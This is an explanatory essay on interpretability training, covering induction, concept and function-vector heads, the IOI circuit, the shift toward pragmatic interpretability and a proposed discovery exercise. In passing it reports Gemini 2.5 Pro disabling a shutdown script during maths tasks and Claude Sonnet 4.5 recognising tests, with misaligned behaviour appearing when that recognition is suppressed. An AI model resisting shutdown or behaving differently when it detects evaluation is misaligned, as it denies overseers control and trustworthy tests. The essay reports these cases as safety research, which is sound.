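In Meta's Llama-2-7b, ablating token heads and ablating concept heads had clearly different effects. Without its token heads, the model could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still translate words and give synonyms. Removing the concept heads had the reverse effect. The model could copy ordinary English words with either group removed, because both groups lead to the same answer. After losing 32 token heads, it paraphrased sentences that it would otherwise have copied, turning "in many cases have caught myself" into "have caught myself many times". The effects of removing token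 heads were less clear in Pythia-6.9b, an open research model, so the division may be less sharp in some models.

Concept heads seem to carry meaning independently of language. The researchers recorded these heads' outputs as the model translated "child" from Spanish to Italian, then inserted them as it translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child".

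The test on repeated random tokens, which learners run in their first exercises, mainly detects the token route. That route may matter less on ordinary text, because the model often has another way to copy there.

### The dispute over in-context learning

In many few-shot tasks, the prompt doesn't contain the answer, so the model can't copy it. For example, after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model has to supply "Cairo". Some attention heads, called function-vector heads, carry a compact representation of the task, such as "give the capital". *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

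To identify function-vector heads, the researchers averaged each head's output over normal prompts for a task. They then inserted this average into prompts with shuffled example answers and measured how much more likely the correct answer became. In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads on this measure included none of the top 2% of induction heads. But heads that scored high on this measure also tended to score fairly high on induction.

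This overlap had confounded earlier ablations. "Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning" (2024) reported that removing the top induction heads considerably harmed few-shot performance, and "In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models" (2026) treats that result as confirmation of the 2022 paper. Yin and Steinhardt also saw performance drop at first. But when they spared the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did substantial harm.

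The result reversed on the loss-based measure. In models with more than 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads, although the difference shrank as models grew. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from using one name for two abilities. There was already a hint of this in the 2022 data, where loss fell by about 0.4 nats between the 50th and 500th tokens in models of almost every size, even though larger models are generally much better at few-shot tasks.

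Induction heads remain essential for some tasks. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all of them reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance on artificial token sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect on any of the models.

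Separately, models may need induction heads to develop function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training and lost them later. They never saw the reverse, and speculated that induction is a stepping stone to function-vector heads.

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) tested the link by training a billion-parameter model without counting its loss on tokens that it could have predicted by induction, which made up 31.7% of the data. The phase change disappeared, and only one of the model's 128 heads ever had a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 in a normally trained model. The altered model's accuracy at repeating random tokens was also 66% lower. At an early checkpoint, a model trained without counting the loss on an equal number of randomly chosen tokens copied almost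 as well as the normal one, so the amount of ignored data wasn't the reason.

The altered model could still do few-shot learning. On 34 tasks that require more than copying, it averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the normal model. When the researchers excluded examples that shared the test question's answer, the altered model averaged 22.1% and the normal one 15.1%. Part of the normal model's original score had evidently come from copying answers from the examples. Function-vector heads also developed in the altered model and still mattered for these tasks.

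The loss-based measure got worse during the altered model's training even as its few-shot ability emerged. On texts where induction could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token, the two models did not differ significantly. This is good evidence that the measure used in 2022 mostly reflects copying of repeated text.

The experiment doesn't rule out that induction plays a part in learning other abilities. Some weak prefix matching remained, and accuracy was low on many tasks. The main comparison used one training run per model, though two further runs and a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results.

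Design choices can also make induction heads more important. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found that models that gained layers during training, or that ran the same block of layers repeatedly, relied more on these heads. In the models that gained layers, most of the strongest induction heads descended from copies of early ones.

### Three claims to keep apart

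A lesson on induction heads can easily merge three claims that have very different support. It is well established that induction heads are common across transformers, as long as the term refers to a head's behaviour.

Researchers do not fully understand induction heads. The simple account is incomplete even for a two-layer model, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the mechanism as more complex in larger models with MLPs, though the core principle stays the same. MLP layers, which the original analysis left out, may be a large part of what is missing. *Reading Without a Reader* compared the best induction head with the MLP in the same layer and found that removing the MLP harmed copying at least about as much as removing the head. In the smallest model, the damage on the study's copying score was 2.16 from removing the MLP and 1.41 from removing the head.

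Whether induction heads explain in-context learning depends on what "in-context learning" means. They account for most of the drop in loss on later tokens in the context in small attention-only models, and they contribute to it in larger ones. For few-shot tasks in models above a billion parameters, the best current evidence points to function-vector heads instead.

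## Does a solved first circuit build or limit the ability to find new ones?

Practice at recognising a known circuit may prepare people to discover new ones, or it may mislead them about how discovery works. In the standard exercise, learners already know what an induction head is and look for heads that fit the description. Researchers looking for a new circuit have only a behaviour to explain, and don't know which components produce it or what those components do.

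### What a known answer teaches

Nanda sorts research skills by how soon a person finds out whether they did well. Someone debugging an experiment finds out in minutes or hours, while someone learning to choose good research ideas may wait months. Nanda advises starting with the skills that give quick feedback, and a solved circuit makes that feedback even quicker. Suppose a learner measures attention 50 positions back instead of 49 on a repeated block of 50 tokens, so that every induction head scores close to zero. Because the circuit is known, the learner can tell that this must be a bug, whereas on an unsolved problem they could wrongly conclude that the model has no such heads.

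The methods also carry over to other work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), from Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, compares designing a careful activation-patching experiment to choosing the best small edit to a prompt. Both involve changing one thing and ruling out other explanations. The team needed this skill when Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working through maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Its written reasoning suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers added to the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

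Knowing about induction also gives learners a simple explanation to rule out first, as Nanda advises, along with bigrams (which token tends to follow which), skip-trigrams and copying. Suppose a model completes this text with "Ann":

> The bike belongs to Tom. The car belongs to Ann. The car belongs to

The model might seem to track who owns what, but an induction head that matches several tokens at once would give the same answer, because "Ann" followed the earlier "car belongs to". A better test is:

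> Tom owns the bike and Ann owns the car. The car belongs to

Now "to" does not appear earlier, so literal induction has nothing to match, and a head that copies earlier names would favour Tom and Ann equally. If the model still picks the right owner when the names and their order vary, these mechanisms are not enough to explain its choice.

### What the exercise leaves out

The standard exercise removes most of the difficulty of finding a circuit, because the learner already knows to look for induction heads and works with a model and a test input that make them easy to see.

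The IOI circuit was much harder to find. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, asked how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. The team traced this to 26 heads with seven roles:

| Role | Heads | What they do in the example |
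|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Record at "went" that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and also signal the repetition |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 | At the final "to", steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
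| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over if a researcher removes the name movers |

One of the four induction heads is head 5.5, which learners find when they search GPT-2 small for induction heads. At the second "John", a textbook induction head would predict "went" again. In this circuit, later heads instead use head 5.5's output to detect that "John" is repeated and to locate the first "John". A learner who had correctly labelled head 5.5 would still not know what it contributes here.

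The researchers worked backwards from the output. They ran the model on a sentence, but replaced one head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution from a sentence containing three unrelated names. For three heads, this sharply reduced the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". The researchers then looked for earlier heads that affected those three heads' queries, found the S-inhibition heads, and continued back through the model. At each step they had to guess what the heads did and design a test of that guess. For example, they suspected that the first three heads copied names, so they passed names through those heads' OV circuits. The same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

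Even after all this, the circuit failed the team's most demanding tests. It also leaves out the MLP layers, although the model could not do the task when the team removed every MLP layer after the first.

Reproducing a published circuit doesn't necessarily show an ability to find new ones. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that designed its own experiments to explain the components of six known circuits. It matched the published explanations about as well as a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and ran no experiments. The underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to have memorised at least one of the circuits and could guess others from superficial cues. Human learners who have read the 2021 and 2022 papers may also be recalling or guessing the answer when they reproduce the induction circuit, though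 the study didn't test people.

Someone used to matching heads to known labels can also easily accept a wrong label. Earlier researchers had described one head in the small open model Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently support this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

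### The objection to toy problems

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued more broadly in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a 2023 series of posts, that mechanistic interpretability relied too much on toy models and simple tasks, for which people can easily think of a plausible algorithm. Thinking of the right hypothesis is much harder on real problems, so success on toy problems is weak evidence that the methods will be useful. Induction heads occur in commercial models, so they are not toys, but the exercise still has the weakness Casper described because it supplies the hypothesis.

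Casper also challenged researchers to study two small networks and work out the secret rule each had learned. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn published solutions to both later that year. Toy problems can therefore test discovery if nobody gives away the answer, though these rules were far simpler than most of what a language model does.

Others defend small models as the right place to begin. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* proposes fully understanding one-layer models before moving to two layers and then four. Nanda recommended small models in 2022 partly because experiments on them are quick, but no longer recommends research on toy models trained on algorithmic tasks, arguing that the field already knows they are sometimes interpretable and that they are too unlike real models to teach much more. Google DeepMind is similarly wary of tiny language models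 such as GPT-2 small, whose quirks may not carry over to frontier models. These concerns about research matter less for training, because a beginner's first projects don't have to produce new knowledge.

### Is circuit-finding still the skill to train?

By September 2025, Nanda described circuit analysis of heads and layers, the approach of the IOI study, as a past fad. Researchers would find the components responsible for a task and then have no clear next step. The components often had no single meaning, and the full explanation was often more complicated than the neat one. Nanda still thinks IOI is worth learning about and patching is useful, but expects a new study to use its circuit to reveal something less obvious about the model.

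After the basics, Nanda wants beginners to practise exploration, the stage of research before there is a definite hypothesis. It often takes up more than half of a project. Nanda suggests throwaway projects of one to five days, such as finding a word that a model was trained to conceal. Nanda also advises beginners to try another approach if they have learned nothing in two hours, and to assume that the right explanation is probably one they haven't thought of yet. That last habit is hard to learn from an exercise that gives the explanation at the start.

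Nanda's team has moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working on safety problems where it can measure progress. Its announcement and Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* both lead with Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it was much better than earlier models at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, with no circuit analysis.

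Anthropic has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote on 3 December that the team had historically focused on breaking models into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the text may miss problems. Another is the need to find out why models have misbehaved, including in attacks on real computer systems. This work requires people who can read and change activations, as learners do with induction heads, but it doesn't always require tracing a whole circuit.

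Some researchers disagree with the change of direction. "An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability", a personal statement by an OpenAI researcher, argues that understanding why a safety method works makes it easier to foresee when it will fail. It also reports progress on circuits. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have 64 channels each, or 1,664 in total, while newer circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. However, these newer circuits come from models trained specifically to be interpretable.

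In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that most neurons are understandable, even in ordinary networks with up to trillions of parameters. If this is right, studying neurons and circuits directly would become much more attractive. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that asking for a practical benefit in advance steers people away from the open-ended curiosity behind many scientific advances.

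Both approaches depend on testing explanations of a model's behaviour, so that is a safer skill to train than circuit-finding alone.

### Evidence from learners and from education research

ARENA surveyed the 29 participants in its January and February 2026 run, its seventh, before and after the course. Their average confidence in identifying circuits rose from 4.2 to 8.7 out of 10, and their confidence in mechanistic interpretability as a whole rose from 3.7 to 7.0. They estimated that learning the interpretability week's material on their own would have taken 3.2 weeks. ARENA concluded that the week had turned beginners into competent practitioners who could contribute to research.

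The survey can't support that conclusion because it measured confidence, not performance on an unfamiliar problem. It also can't isolate the effect of induction heads, since the same week covered IOI, linear probes and sparse autoencoders. Confidence rose in the other subjects too, for example from 6.1 to 9.3 for building one kind of reinforcement learning agent. A large rise could reflect real skill, or exercises that make circuit-finding look easier than it is.

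Accounts by individual learners, such as Kaieda's, are useful for judging the workload and content of the exercises, but finishing the exercises doesn't show that someone can find a new circuit. A direct test would be to teach similar groups different first circuits, then ask everyone to explain a circuit they had never seen.

Education research offers indirect evidence. *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra* (Sweller and Cooper, 1985) compared students who studied worked solutions with students who practised solving problems. Those who studied solutions were later faster and made fewer errors, but only on problems with the same structure as the examples. *The Expertise Reversal Effect* (Kalyuga, Ayres and colleagues, 2003) reviewed evidence that detailed guidance helps beginners but can become useless or harmful as they gain experience.

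If these findings apply to interpretability, a solved circuit is a sensible place to start, but learners won't automatically find circuits with a different structure. After one or two solved examples, they may gain more from an unsolved problem than from another full explanation. The comparison is loose, because ARENA's learners write code instead of only studying solutions. They may also need guidance for only a short time. ARENA's seventh run received about 370 applications, and seven of its participants held or were pursuing technical doctorates.

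### An exercise that withholds the answer

Two people can practise discovery on a small open model whose circuits no well-known paper describes, so that an AI assistant is less likely to have memorised the answers. One partner picks a head and collects 40 short passages of ordinary text. Ablating the head should clearly raise the model's loss on 20 of them and barely change it on the other 20. The learner receives ten passages from each group, labelled by group, with no hint about what the head does. The partner keeps the other 20 passages.

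Before running the model, the learner writes down several hypotheses, including at least one that is not from a course. Each needs predictions that could turn out wrong, for example:

| Hypothesis | On repeated random tokens | On ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Literal induction | Attention goes 49 places back with a 50-token block and 19 back with a 20-token block | Ablation does most harm where a sequence of tokens recurs |
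| Previous-token head | Attention goes one place back, whatever the block length | Attention still goes one place back |
| Copying of meanings | Little or no attention to the token after the earlier copy | Ablation does most harm where a word's meaning recurs in another form |

The learner then runs experiments, revises the explanation and uses it to pick the ten hidden passages where ablation does harm. Guessing would get five right on average, and eight or more only about 1% of the time, so a score of eight is good evidence that the learner knows when the head matters. To check an account of how the head works, the learner also has to predict the results of patching its inputs.

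The last step is to repeat the analysis on an untrained copy of the model, with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that many interpretability methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of such networks. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. If the analysis produces an equally convincing explanation of the untrained head, the learner should doubt the original one.
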